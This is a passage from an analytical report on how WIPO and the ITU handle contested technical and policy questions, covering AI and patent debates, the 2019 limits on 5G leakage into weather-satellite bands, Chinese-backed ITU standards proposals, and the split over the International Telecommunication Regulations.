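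Few governments have had a strong reason to seek a treaty, partly because national bodies have been deciding these questions themselves. The revised paper cites decisions by the British, European and American patent offices, which all refused applications that named an AI system called DABUS as the inventor. When offices reach the same result separately, there is less need for a treaty, at least on that point. Governments disagree more about training data, and much more money is at stake, so a treaty on it would be more useful but harder to agree.

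Politics outside WIPO has also become less favourable to multilateral agreement. At a congress in São Paulo that summer held by ATRIP, an association of intellectual property scholars, Josef Drexl of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition said that multilateral cooperation had become relatively less important (ATRIP, 2026). Carlos Correa, who heads the South Centre, pointed to recent agreements in which Cambodia and Argentina accepted strong intellectual property protection in exchange for limits on American tariffs (ATRIP, 2026). A government that can get the rules it wants from one country at a time has less reason to negotiate with all of them together.

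Waiting to draft a treaty was also defensible. The 2020 glossary generally used "AI" to mean "narrow AI", programs that perform individual tasks, and said it was unclear when more general systems would arrive. A treaty built on that definition would have fitted the general-purpose models of 2026 badly. WIPO's members wrote the digital clauses of 1996 in under a year, based largely on forecasts.

WIPO sees dialogue as valuable because governments that share a vocabulary and know the arguments make better decisions later. When the comments arrived in 2020, Francis Gurry, then Director General, said in WIPO's *More than 250 Submissions Received on AI and IP Policy Public Consultation* (2020) that governments and others had called the questions "a thorough foundation for the future discussions". His remark is evidence that the questions were well received, but WIPO's own accounts of the process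 don't identify any national law or court ruling that drew on the talks, which would be evidence of an effect.

Critics complain that WIPO has started to act before its members have decided what they want. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *From AI Policy to AI Infrastructure*, written in July 2026, notes that WIPO was already developing AI tools for trademark examiners and running a technical programme on AI, while the Forum where governments would discuss the overall direction was still four months away. The Centre is right about the dates, but whether the order matters depends on how far the technical work limits later choices.

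### How long a WIPO treaty takes

WIPO's record on treaties is relevant to any proposal for one on AI. Its copyright committee has had a treaty for broadcasters on its agenda since 1998. The basic aim of helping broadcasters stop signal theft has wide support, but governments disagree about whether broadcasters should only be able to stop people from intercepting a transmission or should also control later uses of recordings. The wider right could give a television station some control over a film whose copyright belongs to someone else or has expired.

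In 2006 WIPO's General Assembly agreed to call a conference for the following year if the committee could first settle the treaty's objectives, scope and object of protection. The committee failed, and the conference never met. More than twenty-five years after it took up the subject, the committee was still revising drafts. Agreement became harder because each new way of distributing programmes, from websites to streaming services, reopened the question of what counts as a broadcast.

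The treaty on genetic resources took almost as long, and its history shows how such a deadlock can end. Many developing countries wanted patent applicants to disclose when an invention drew on their plants or on Indigenous Peoples' knowledge of them. Countries with large drug and biotechnology industries feared that this requirement would make patents less secure. As each side protected its position, the committee's working texts filled with brackets marking wording that had not been agreed.

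In 2019 the committee's chair, Ian Goss of Australia, wrote a clean draft of his own. In July 2022 the General Assembly, at the urging of African governments, decided to hold a conference no later than 2024 and to use Goss's text as the starting point. These two decisions meant that delegations could no longer prevent a treaty just by leaving the committee's text in brackets. Jukka Liedes had played a similar part as chairman in 1996.

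The treaty was a narrow bargain. When an invention is based on genetic resources, applicants must disclose the country of origin or, if they do not know it, the source. If it is based on associated traditional knowledge, they must name the people or community who provided it. Patent offices need not check these disclosures, and a country may not revoke a patent solely because its owner failed to disclose, unless there was fraudulent intent. Correa counted the treaty among the victories of the global south, which is fair, since developing countries had asked for a disclosure rule and got one. But rich countries conceded little. New evidence seems to have played almost no part in the breakthrough, which came from a deadline, a single author and a smaller demand.

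The rest of the subject went back to the committee, whose forty-ninth session was scheduled for December 2024. WIPO staff prepared the *Glossary of Key Terms Related to Intellectual Property and Genetic Resources* (2024) for that session.

The talks on AI have produced no comparable demand. The 2020 paper contains dozens of questions, and no bloc of governments has spent two decades pressing for action on any one of them. The nearest equivalent to the disclosure rule is a possible requirement that patent applicants declare what part AI played. It would be narrow and easy to comply with, and governments could still disagree about everything else, but examiners would have trouble proving a declaration false.

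### The AI Infrastructure Interchange

WIPO's newest initiative, the AI Infrastructure Interchange, avoids the treaty problem because it "does not set policy or legal standards" (*Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII)*, WIPO factsheet, 2026). WIPO launched it on 17 March 2026, after participants in the eleventh session of the Conversation had stressed the need to move beyond policy discussion to practical and technical matters. "Infrastructure" here means the systems that identify works and their owners, not data centres. One example is the identifiers in music files that help to distribute royalties when someone streams a song. The Interchange also covers watermarks (signals in a picture or recording that software can detect), metadata that describes a file's origin, and tools for finding unauthorized copies.

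The Technical Exchange Network does the work. According to WIPO's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange (AIII) Launch Event*, it has over 90 experts from dozens of countries, drawn from technology firms, AI developers, rightsholders, individual creators, universities and civil society. Experts apply, and WIPO's staff choose among them. Members contribute voluntarily, work in English and set the network's direction. Their first job is to map the existing tools and the problems that AI raises for creative industries.

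They meet in private under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Governments and outsiders can question the network and suggest topics at an annual public meeting. WIPO set the first for 11 November 2026, the day after the Forum. The Centre on Knowledge Governance's *WIPO Launches Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* also mentions a government expert group that will pass information to policymakers.

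WIPO defends this design by arguing, reasonably, that the private sector builds most such systems and that they work only if they fit how different industries operate. Engineers from rival companies may also speak more freely when nobody will quote them. The Interchange could produce something useful soon, because a record company and an AI developer can agree on a format for labelling files without agreeing on whether training requires a licence.

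Technical standards and policy are hard to keep separate for long. For example, the network might favour a label by which owners can refuse AI training, and the label might depend on an identifier that record companies already use and most illustrators do not. If a parliament later lets owners refuse training only through a recognized label, record companies will already be protected, while most illustrators will first have to adopt the identifier. This could happen without anyone at WIPO voting on it. The Centre says that governance increasingly works through technical standards and software as well as treaties, and asks how far decisions on identifiers and metadata will shape later policy. WIPO itself expects some influence, since it says on its *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Interchange* web page that the work will let governments make "more informed policy decisions".

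The choice of subject also favours some answers. As the Centre notes, WIPO defines infrastructure as tools that rightsholders and creators developed to protect their rights and build businesses. Advocates of "Public AI" use the word to mean AI systems that the public could govern and share, and the network largely does not address their concerns.

None of this amounts to capture, and control by one industry is less likely because the network includes both rightsholders and AI developers, who want opposite things on AI training. Individual creators and civil society are more likely to be underrepresented, because volunteers without an employer's support will find it harder to attend every meeting. WIPO has promised to publish what the network produces, but the meetings are confidential, so outsiders will be able to read a proposal on watermarks without learning who argued for it or which objections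 the members rejected.

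## The ITU's 2019 decision on 5G and weather satellites

In the WIPO cases, delegates argued mostly about law and interests, because there was little to measure. In late 2019 the ITU's members had to decide how much radio power 5G equipment may leak into the frequencies that weather satellites observe, a question engineers could address with calculations. They had ten technical studies, but the results depended on untested assumptions, and governments had to bargain over what the studies did not settle.

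### A faint signal at a fixed frequency

Water vapour in the air gives off weak radio waves. Satellites measure them near 23.8 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles per second) to estimate how much vapour lies below, which forecasters need to know to predict rain and storms. The instrument transmits nothing and adds up all the power that reaches it between 23.6 and 24.0 GHz, where the Radio Regulations prohibit all transmissions. American satellites have measured in this band since at least 1998, and European and Japanese ones do too, according to a list from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The satellites cannot move to a quieter frequency because the physics of water vapour determines where it emits.

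The signal is extremely small. *Modifying Emissions Limits* (2024), a rule of the US Federal Communications Commission, quotes an example from a committee of the Academies. One pixel of a Japanese instrument covers about 200 square kilometres. Dry land of that size emits about 26 watts in the band, in all directions, and the instrument catches less than a trillionth of it. Good forecasts need a reading accurate to 0.05 degrees, which requires stray emissions from the whole pixel to stay below 0.004 watts.

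Mobile operators wanted the range from 24.25 to 27.5 GHz for 5G because it has room for the wide channels that very fast connections need. This range starts only 0.25 GHz above the satellites' band, and every transmitter leaks a little power outside its own channel. A satellite cannot distinguish this leaked power from natural radiation. *Modeling the Impact of 5G Leakage on Weather Prediction* (2020) explains that a weather model will probably treat the leak as extra radiation from the atmosphere and miscalculate the amount of vapour, which may make the regional forecast wrong.

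The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency, made the case to Asian and Pacific governments for protecting Earth-observing satellites. WMO's *Elements related to the protection of EESS (passive)* (2018), whose title uses the ITU's abbreviation for these satellites, explains why a weak leak can do more damage than a strong one. Forecasters discard the impossible readings that a strong leak produces, but a weak leak produces plausible readings that go into the model as real data. WMO added that the error would grow slowly as operators installed more stations, and that by the time anyone noticed, the networks would be too big to change. Because the instruments work this way, a lack of complaints from forecasters is little evidence that the readings are sound.

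WMO also made an economic argument, valuing weather forecasts at €61.4 billion a year to the European Union and crediting about €4.9 billion of that to Europe's Metop satellites. Those satellites carry several instruments, so the €4.9 billion figure doesn't measure the cost of losing some accuracy in one band.

### How a radio conference reaches a decision

Each world radiocommunication conference sets the agenda for the next, so governments choose a subject about four years before they revise the Radio Regulations to address it. In 2015 they asked for studies of 5G in several bands above 24 GHz, and they met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in October and November 2019 to decide on those bands.

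*Spectrum Management* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the steps in between. ITU expert groups first agree on the inputs, such as how 5G antennas behave, how many stations operators will install and how much interference a satellite can tolerate. Governments, space agencies and companies then carry out sharing studies, which are computer models of two radio services operating side by side. The modellers place simulated 5G stations on a map, add up the leaked power that would reach a satellite, compare the total with the level the ITU allows, and calculate the leakage limit needed to stay within it. A task group reviewed these studies at five meetings between May 2017 and August 2018.

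The task group drafted a preparatory text that set out several options, which the ITU calls methods, without choosing among them. The ITU's *CPM text for WRC-19 A.I 1.13* (2018), a set of amendments from twenty European governments, shows the draft as it stood in August 2018. One method changed nothing, another opened the band to 5G on compulsory conditions, and a third made the same conditions optional. Even the range of frequencies to which the leakage limit would apply was still in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed.

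Delegates also disagreed about whether to put a limit in the treaty or leave it to a voluntary ITU Recommendation. The draft lists the objections to a Recommendation: several study groups would have to work on the text, a single government could block it, and the satellites would have no protection in the meantime.

Before the conference, governments agree on common positions in regional bodies, one each for Europe, the Americas, Africa, the Arab states and the Asia-Pacific, because a proposal from a whole region arrives with support. Outsiders can also make their case at this stage. WMO and the equipment makers both sent papers to the Asia-Pacific body's January 2019 meeting in Busan, and most of the figures below come from those two papers.

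### The proposals on one scale

Engineers state leakage limits in decibels, which express large ratios as small numbers. A difference of *d* decibels is a power ratio of 10^(*d*/10), so 10 decibels means ten times the power and 3 decibels means about twice. Decibel-watts (dBW) measure power relative to one watt, so a limit of −30 dBW is a thousandth of a watt, and −33 dBW is about half that. The 2019 limits apply to the total power a station leaks in all directions into any 200 megahertz of the satellites' band.

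| Position | Base station limit (dBW per 200 MHz) | Leaked power (milliwatts) | Compared with the first adopted limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, existing domestic rule | −20 | 10 | 20 times as much |
| Arab states, as a voluntary limit | −32 | 0.63 | 1.3 times as much |
| African states, preliminary | −32 to −37 | 0.63 to 0.20 | 1.3 to 0.4 times as much |
| **Adopted, first stage** | **−33** | **0.50** | |
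| Equipment makers | −33.5 | 0.45 | slightly less |
| **Adopted, after 1 September 2027** | **−39** | **0.13** | a quarter |
| Europe | −42 | 0.06 | an eighth |
| WMO and European space agencies, for full protection | −54 | 0.004 | about 1/126 |

The American and WMO figures differ by 34 decibels, a factor of about 2,500. Phones and other user devices had separate and somewhat looser limits. WMO wanted −50 dBW and Europe −38, and the conference adopted −29, falling to −35.

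European governments had set their −42 limit in July 2018, after a public consultation, to share the burden. The weather agencies took part in that work but disliked the result, which allowed 10 to 12 decibels more leakage than their own studies supported. By December, WMO was telling Asian governments that −42 was the "absolute minimum" and that it could not compromise further.

The makers' trade association, GSA (2018), whose members include Ericsson, Huawei, Nokia, Qualcomm and Samsung, called a limit of −42 unworkable. Even at −37, it said, preliminary industry studies showed a substantial loss of performance. Outdoor base stations would have to stay 1 to 1.5 GHz away from the satellites' band, so operators would lose between a quarter and two-fifths of the 5G range. WMO replied, reasonably, that Europe had chosen this range as its main high-frequency band for 5G, and that its governments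 would hardly have adopted a limit they believed would ruin it. But WMO was inferring this from the governments' behaviour, while the makers knew what their filters could do.

### Three assumptions behind the numbers

The studies' results for base stations ranged from about −30 to −55 dBW, a ratio of roughly 300. *Additional Sharing Study Results Using the NASA GPM Sensor*, by NASA and the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA, shows how such a spread arises. It modelled two million square kilometres of North America. The ITU allows stray power at the satellite to exceed −166 dBW in no more than 0.01% of cases.

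The modellers first estimated the number of base stations. The area has 1.78 million square kilometres of land, of which 5% counts as built up under ITU guidance. The guidance puts hotspots with 10 stations per square kilometre on 3% of the built-up land and hotspots with 30 on another 7%, an average of 2.4 across all built-up land. That gives 213,600 base stations, of which 16%, or 34,176, transmit at any moment. If each leaked −20 dBW, the total would exceed the tolerance by 25.2 decibels, so each could leak at most −45.2 dBW. Phones also leak, so the modellers halved the base stations' share of the tolerance, which lowered the limit to −48.2 dBW. They halved it again to allow for other radio services, which lowered the limit to −51.2 dBW. With a different antenna model, the same steps gave −41.8 dBW.

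The antenna therefore mattered most in this study, by more than 9 decibels. A 5G base station has an array of small elements, 64 in the American model, which work together to aim a narrow beam at each user. The ITU's reference document on these antennas assumes that leaked power is not coordinated in this way and spreads widely, as it would from a single element, so more of it goes up towards satellites. The industry side argued that leaked power stays in the beam, which usually points down at people in the street. WMO estimated that the industry's assumption alone cut the calculated interference by 7 to 8 decibels, a factor of five or six.

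According to WMO, governments repeatedly asked the makers for antenna measurements and received none. The task group compromised, concluding that the leak might stay in the beam "to some extent" but that the standard formula could understate what escapes at the sides. WMO then reran the beam model with slightly different antennas and with 1% to 3% of users on upper floors, which pointed a few beams upwards. Interference rose by 5 to 10 decibels, which could cancel the industry's advantage. This was also only a simulation, but it moved the burden of proof onto the makers, who could have measured one of their own antennas.

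WMO made the second disputed assumption, about where the stations would be. Under the agreed guidance, a satellite pixel of 170 square kilometres over the Paris region, home to more than four million people, would contain 406 base stations, about 65 of them transmitting at once. WMO and the space agencies kept the national total but placed stations where people live, with a cap of ten per square kilometre, which put 1,443 in the same pixel. This raised the interference by 5.5 decibels and explains most of the difference between WMO's −54 and the other studies' results. WMO's placement is more realistic if 5G in this range is for crowded cities, as the makers said. But it departed from the agreed inputs, a fault WMO also found in its opponents' studies.

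The third assumption was 5G's share of the total interference that the ITU tolerates from all sources. The ITU's expert group on satellite sensing advised giving 5G half, which tightens 5G's limit by 3 decibels. Several studies gave 5G all of it, which is hard to defend on engineering grounds because other services already leak into the band.

Modellers disagreed about which assumptions to use, but their models gave similar results when the assumptions were the same. With the single-element antenna, the agreed number of stations and half the tolerance, studies by France, the European space agencies, Brazil, Ericsson and Nokia all produced base station limits between −42 and −49 dBW. Ericsson and Nokia would have to meet the limit themselves.

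GSA told Asian governments that most studies found −32 to −37 dBW sufficient. The task group's summary supports this only for studies that assumed a beamed leak, and mainly for those that also gave 5G the whole tolerance for interference. GSA had a better argument about margins. Equipment ages, heats up and varies from unit to unit, so makers have to build it to leak less than the legal limit, but most models assumed every station leaks exactly the limit. When Ericsson's modellers allowed for this, their results loosened to between −30 and −33 dBW.

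### American agencies against each other

The United States submitted no final study to the task group because its agencies could not agree on one. The FCC regulates commercial radio, while the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages the frequencies that federal agencies use. NTIA, NOAA and NASA wanted strict limits based on modelling by NOAA and NASA. The FCC wanted the −20 dBW limit in its rules, a general-purpose figure it had long applied to other services.

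According to GAO, NOAA prepared five studies for the five task group meetings, and the first four were submitted. The fourth was submitted only after NOAA and the FCC agreed that it would include results from both sides' methods, with NOAA's in square brackets to mark them as provisional. In August 2018, the agencies deadlocked on the fifth. The FCC and industry representatives asked to see the intermediate steps of the calculation, which NOAA's commercial software could not supply. NASA and NOAA then produced a joint study with NASA's own software, apparently the one described above, and showed it to the FCC in March 2019. The FCC objected to its assumptions about 5G networks and satellite sensors. NASA and NOAA replied that these came from ITU expert groups in which the FCC had taken part.

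Shortly before a key international meeting, the FCC asked the Executive Office of the President to back its position. Officials later gave GAO differing accounts of how the government had decided, and some did not know who had made the final choice. The United States went into the pre-conference meetings supporting −20 dBW, although the studies it had already submitted pointed to a much stricter limit. FCC officials told GAO, correctly, that a country may base its position on things other than technical studies. Other governments did so too, but no study supported the American figure.

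The FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, defended the position in a letter to Congress. According to Next TV's *Pai to Hill*, he called the NOAA and NASA studies "unvalidated and badly flawed" and their objections last-minute. Pai had a point about the timing. The FCC had asked for views on leakage limits and on this band in 2014, and NOAA first commented in June 2018. NOAA told the auditors that it had lacked the technical details to comment sooner, and the auditors replied that it could have told the FCC so. Late objections can still be correct, but the delay had a practical effect. The FCC auctioned licences for the band between March and May 2019, so by the time of the conference American companies had paid for frequencies on the basis of the looser rule.

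### A limit in two stages

Delegates negotiated for four weeks at the conference. PolicyTracker, a news service on radio spectrum, reports that they called their solution "grandfather backwards". Base stations may leak up to −33 dBW at first, but those that come into use after 1 September 2027 may leak only up to −39 dBW. The limit tightens as networks grow, on the reasoning that a few leaky stations do little harm. According to PolicyTracker, delegates accepted this because they badly wanted one set of worldwide conditions for 5G in this range, and the likely alternative was a different rule in each region.

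The ITU's *Resolution 750 (Rev.WRC-19)* (2019) lists the limits in its table of binding values, so the attempt to make them voluntary failed. But stations that predate the deadline keep the −33 limit for as long as they run, and each may leak as much as four new stations combined. The resolution also bars the ITU's radio bureau from checking compliance, which leaves enforcement to national regulators.

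The first stage looks like a win for industry. Its limits, −33 dBW for base stations and −29 for phones, are slightly looser than the −33.5 and −29.7 that the makers had proposed eleven months earlier as the strictest values needed. They match the results of studies that assumed a beamed leak and gave 5G the whole tolerance. The second stage went against the makers. Its limit of −39 is stricter than the −37 they had said would do substantial damage, and it falls within the results of studies that assumed a beamed leak but kept half the tolerance for other services. WMO got neither full protection nor the −42 it had called its last offer. Even new stations after 2027 may leak twice as much as that.

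This falls well short of regulatory capture. The equipment makers' strongest argument was an assumption about antennas that only they could easily have tested, and governments let them rely on it without supplying measurements. A negotiating rule could fix this weakness by applying the default model until somebody supplies data. But the weather agencies moved the final limit 19 decibels, a factor of about 80, from the American starting point. European governments with large equipment makers of their own supported them for much of that change.

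### Rules and evidence since 2019

The conference limits took years to become American law. In June 2021 NTIA (2021), writing for NOAA and NASA, urged the FCC to adopt them and to encourage operators to meet the stricter limits early. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that researchers at a congressional hearing that July still doubted that the limits would prevent interference. The FCC adopted them in November 2024, effective 13 January 2025. Until then, its rule allowed twenty times as much leakage as the first-stage limit.

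The FCC extended the limits to all mobile services in the band but refused to make them stricter. The Academies' committee had asked for a limit like Europe's −42 or WMO's −55. It pointed out that a single phone at the second-stage limit could leak about a tenth of the 4 milliwatts that a satellite can tolerate from a whole pixel, and that a city would have thousands of phones. The FCC called such concerns speculative and said that nobody had submitted technical data to justify a stricter figure. It also argued that a limit unique to the United States would undermine international harmony, although the treaty sets only a maximum and countries can adopt stricter limits.

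The FCC's main evidence was a comparison with the nearly 40,000 fixed microwave links that operators already run just below the satellites' band. These links operate under a limit as loose as the old −20 dBW, and no party had shown that they harm the satellites. This comparison is the closest the FCC's reasoning comes to a field test, but it is weak because, as WMO said in 2018, a small leak looks like weather. Fixed links also send their beams along the ground to other fixed antennas, while 5G stations steer theirs towards moving users. In a later filing to the FCC about another band, the National Academies said that some contamination of satellite data between 23.6 and 24 GHz had already appeared, but detecting contamination does not identify the transmitter responsible, and 5G is only one candidate.

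The other evidence also comes mostly from modelling. *Will Emerging Millimeter-Wave Cellular Networks Cause Harmful Interference to Weather Satellites?* (2022) observed that engineering analysis was still sparse, and that some earlier estimates exceeded the ITU's tolerance but it was not yet known whether realistic networks would. In November 2026 a team at Rutgers University published a simulation of dense city networks in 2040. Its worst case was an error of 3.75 degrees in the satellite reading, according to DoNews' *5G信号泄漏或干扰气象卫星水汽观测*, a brief that an AI model wrote for a Chinese news site. That would be 75 times the 0.05 degrees that forecasters want, and would put 12-hour rainfall forecasts out by as much as 10 millimetres. The result depends on the same kinds of assumptions about stations and antennas as the 2018 studies.

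UN bodies returned to the subject in September 2026, when they warned that governments must protect the frequencies used to observe the Earth, as Euronews' *Radio frequencies vital to Earth observation must be guarded, UN says* (2026) reported. American regulators are having the same argument over the satellite band at 36 to 37 GHz. In Communications Daily's *Wireless industry opposes tighter emissions limits for high band operations* (2025), one carrier objects that stricter limits would upset the "investment-backed expectations" of companies that bought licences under the old rules. Ericsson said there was no sound basis for reopening a limit that the FCC had set in 2016. The Academies' committee urged the FCC to act before operators build large networks. It noted that companies were already complaining about the cost of refitting equipment, although they had so far run only experimental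 stations in the lower part of the new 5G band.

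## ITU technical standards: facial recognition, internet protocols and AI

Governments wrote the 2019 5G limits into a treaty, but most of what the ITU produces is voluntary technical standards, and company engineers write much of it. In 2019 Chinese companies were behind proposals for facial recognition standards and for a redesign of the internet's basic protocol. Critics saw both as attempts by one country's industry to write rules for everyone. Governments were also still arguing over a telecommunications treaty that had divided them in 2012. They took that dispute and the question of the ITU's role in AI to a conference in Doha in November 2026.

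### From a company's paper to a standard

The ITU's standards sector divides its work among study groups, each with a subject such as security, multimedia or the signalling that sets up calls. Work begins when a member submits a contribution proposing a new topic or new wording. If the study group takes up the topic, it appoints an editor, and a smaller group of specialists revises the draft over several meetings as more contributions come in. Nobody votes at this stage. A member who dislikes the draft has to argue against it at a meeting or submit better text, and if no one does, the draft goes forward.

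Approval then follows one of two routes. Most standards take the fast one, which is meant for technical matters. When the study group agrees that a draft is ready, the ITU puts it online for four weeks so that governments and Sector Members can comment. If nobody raises a substantive objection, the draft becomes a Recommendation without a vote by governments.

The slow route is for drafts with policy or regulatory implications, such as those on telephone numbers and charges. The ITU consults every government for at least three months, and at least 70% of those that reply must support going ahead. The study group decides at its next meeting, where a single government can block the draft.

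The approval route therefore depends largely on whether the study group sees a draft as technical, and the members who know most about a topic tend to be the ones who proposed it. A standard for how a camera sends images to a database looks like engineering. If it also lists what the database should record about each face, it is partly policy, but it can still take the fast route unless someone in the group asks for the slow one.

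In the early 2020s, a company paid at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year to join the ITU's standards sector as a full Sector Member. An associate paid 10,600 francs and could take part in one study group, and a university in a rich country paid 3,975. The ITU can waive the fee for some international organizations. These fees are small for a large manufacturer but significant for a small campaign group, which would also need someone able to follow the engineering for two years.

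According to eTrade for all's *ITU's Global Symposium for Regulators 2026 outlines guidelines* (2026), the ITU has 194 Member States and over 1,000 other members, including companies, universities and civil society groups. Far fewer attend any one meeting. According to ITU's *Executive Summary of SG11 meeting* (2026), 196 delegates from 42 countries attended the July 2026 meeting of the study group on signalling and protocols in Geneva, which means more than three-quarters of Member States had no delegate there.

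It is harder to establish who writes the standards. Most contributions require a member login, so outsiders can seldom read them. One-page corrections and complete drafts are also counted equally, so a country's share of contributions is only a rough measure of its effort and is even less reliable as a measure of its influence.

### Facial recognition

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported on leaked ITU documents in which ZTE, Dahua, China Telecom and other Chinese companies proposed standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. The newspaper said the facial recognition draft described uses such as spotting wanted people in public places and checking employees' attendance, and listed race and skin colour among the features that a database should hold. Chinese companies had made every proposal on surveillance technology in the previous three years, and about half had already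 become standards.

The companies' evidence was their experience of building and selling such systems. That experience is useful when a city needs one firm's cameras to work with another's software, but it has no bearing on whether a database should record race. Article 19, a free-expression group based in London, objected that the drafts had strayed from specifications into policy, and that almost nobody with a background in human rights or data protection attended the meetings.

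In the same month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 facial recognition programs. In one-to-one matching, many of them wrongly matched Asian and Black faces ten to a hundred times as often as white ones, although some programs written in Asia showed no such gap for Asian faces. A study group could have used results like these to discuss what error rate to allow in police systems. But the scientists who run such tests mostly take their work to a biometrics committee run jointly by two other standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

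The publicity came after the ITU had adopted the first batch of standards, and its multimedia group went on working on camera systems afterwards.

### New IP

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules that networks use to address and forward data. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers, maintains it. Anyone may take part in the IETF without paying or joining, and networks choose whether to adopt its protocols. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU design a different protocol, which they called New IP.

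The proponents argued that future uses such as holographic calls, remote surgery and factory control would need data to arrive within a guaranteed time, a guarantee that today's internet does not provide. They also said that satellites and small sensors would need more flexible addresses, and that security should be built in from the start. Much of this argument came from an ITU group on the networks of 2030, chaired by a Huawei engineer.

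The IETF replied that it had seen no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs. Its engineers were already working on guaranteed delivery times, and it warned that a wholesale replacement would produce networks that could not easily exchange data. Several Western governments and the organization that allocates internet addresses in Europe also objected. Some critics thought the design would make it easier for a state to identify users and cut them off. Huawei denied any such purpose and described the project as purely technical.

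The evidence favoured the IETF. The proponents were forecasting demand for services that hardly anyone was using, and even if they were right, meeting that demand did not necessarily require a new protocol. The IETF had for decades adapted the existing protocol to uses its designers never imagined. But it was also protecting its own role, and would have resisted moving protocol design to the ITU whatever the proposal's merits.

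The study groups did not agree to take up the work, and by the end of 2020 New IP as first proposed had effectively failed at the ITU. The companies kept submitting narrower parts of it under other names. The wider dispute continues. In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF, told its members it would resist "alternative network models" that risk centralizing control of routing and addressing in the ITU.

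### The charge of capture

The ITU's defenders respond to the charge that Chinese industry has captured its standards work by saying that any member could have attended the meetings and that nobody has to follow the standards.

New IP supports the point about attendance. Huawei had most of the advantages associated with capture, including a ministry's backing, an engineer chairing the group that wrote the background study, and enough staff to cover the meetings. It lost because people who understood the subject and disliked the proposal attended. Facial recognition is a harder case. Western firms also sell the technology, and their governments could have sent delegates but preferred to work through ISO and IEC. No member of the study group represented the people the cameras would film, who had the most reason to object.

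ITU standards are voluntary, but regulations, tenders and contracts can make them binding. World Trade Organization rules tell governments to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. A ministry without its own engineers may copy an ITU text into a tender, which the Financial Times reported was common in Africa, the Middle East and Asia. Companies may also have to comply because of contracts they sign. In a survey summarized in ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), telecom operators in one region said that their commercial agreements refer directly to ITU Recommendations.

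A narrow group came close to controlling the surveillance standards, partly because everyone else stayed away. It is less clear whether the standards benefited that group at the public's expense. Chinese firms were selling surveillance systems abroad before the standards existed, so the standards may have reflected the market more than they shaped it. A researcher could test this by counting how many public tenders for camera systems cite an ITU standard that only one country's firms already met.

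### The treaty that split in 2012

The 1988 version of the International Telecommunication Regulations, a binding treaty, dealt mostly with how national telephone companies connected international calls and shared the revenue. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to update it. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted the treaty to cover parts of the internet, while the United States and most of Europe opposed this.

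The final text included articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, or spam. The conference also attached a non-binding resolution encouraging the ITU to take a larger part in internet matters. Supporters pointed out that the treaty expressly excluded the content of communications. Opponents answered that a government can hardly act against spam without examining the content of messages, and that the resolution would be used to expand the ITU's role further. Most of the states present signed, but the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and many others refused, so some countries now apply the 1988 treaty and others the 2012 one.

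Hardly any of this dispute was about facts. The ITU has since convened three expert groups on the treaty, which met sixteen times between 2017 and January 2026. The last group was instructed to look for empirical data on whether telecom operators still use the rules.

The members gave opposite answers. A group of European governments surveyed operators in their region and found none that used the treaty or had had a problem because it exists in two versions. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), a body of Russia and other former Soviet states, joined Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan in submitting data showing that operators in their region do apply the treaty, both by citing it in contracts and by following its provisions without naming it. Both findings can be true because the markets differ, but each side asked its own operators and got the answer that suited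 its position. The members could have used a joint questionnaire with the same wording in every region at little cost.

Even a good survey would not have settled whether to revise the treaty, because one government can see disuse as a reason to let it lapse and another as a reason to modernize it. Supporters of revision wanted a new text to cover subjects including AI, cybersecurity, satellite constellations, privacy, spam and taxation. Opponents thought a treaty was too rigid for such fast-changing markets.

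The expert group was open to all Member States and Sector Members, and the ITU published a list of who submitted what. The list contains 56 papers, not counting agendas and draft reports.

| Submitter | Papers |
|---|---|
| "Hill" | 24 |
| Russia, its neighbours and the RCC | 9 |
| European governments, jointly | 8 |
| Sub-Saharan African governments | 5 |
| United States | 4 |
| Egypt, once with Saudi Arabia | 3 |
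| China, once with South Africa | 2 |
| Paraguay | 1 |

"Hill" is apparently the consultancy of Richard Hill, a former ITU official who worked on the preparations for Dubai. One small submitter therefore wrote over two-fifths of the papers, but they had modest influence. Hill wanted the group to go through the treaty provision by provision. Others thought this was outside its mandate, and the review appears only in an annex, as Hill's individual statement.

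The annex contains the most direct attempt to write AI rules into an ITU treaty. Hill proposed that governments should "endeavour to ensure" that AI systems used for the international telecommunication network are transparent and that their training data and architectures are disclosed. Builders would be accountable for what the systems produce, and no AI system would have full autonomous control of critical infrastructure used for the network. In January 2026 Hill submitted another paper calling for AI "red lines". The ideas are serious, and the limit on autonomous control is about as close as anyone in this process came to a rule on advanced AI. The main text of the report does not take up the proposals, although it lists AI among the subjects some members wanted a revised treaty to address.

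The group ended with four options. Governments could stop discussing the treaty, pause until they agreed on how to proceed, convene another expert group, or call a new conference to revise or abolish it. There was no consensus on any option. In its own statement, the RCC argued that countries with no interest in the treaty should not be able to prevent others from improving it, and suggested a conference hosted by whichever country holds the ITU's standards assembly in 2028. After the group's last meeting, RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) reported that the proposals from its side had received significant attention. They did receive that attention, but the final report gives them no more weight than the other proposals.

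### The ITU's work on AI

Governments gave the ITU a mandate on AI in *Resolution 214* (2022), which they adopted at their previous four-yearly conference, in Bucharest. Its title ties AI to telecommunications. The ITU's standards assembly in 2024 and development conference in 2025 added their own resolutions. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* describes what is apparently the 2025 resolution as a "binding recommendation". Egypt proposed that resolution, which directs the ITU's development arm to provide technical help and training but does not oblige governments to do anything about AI.

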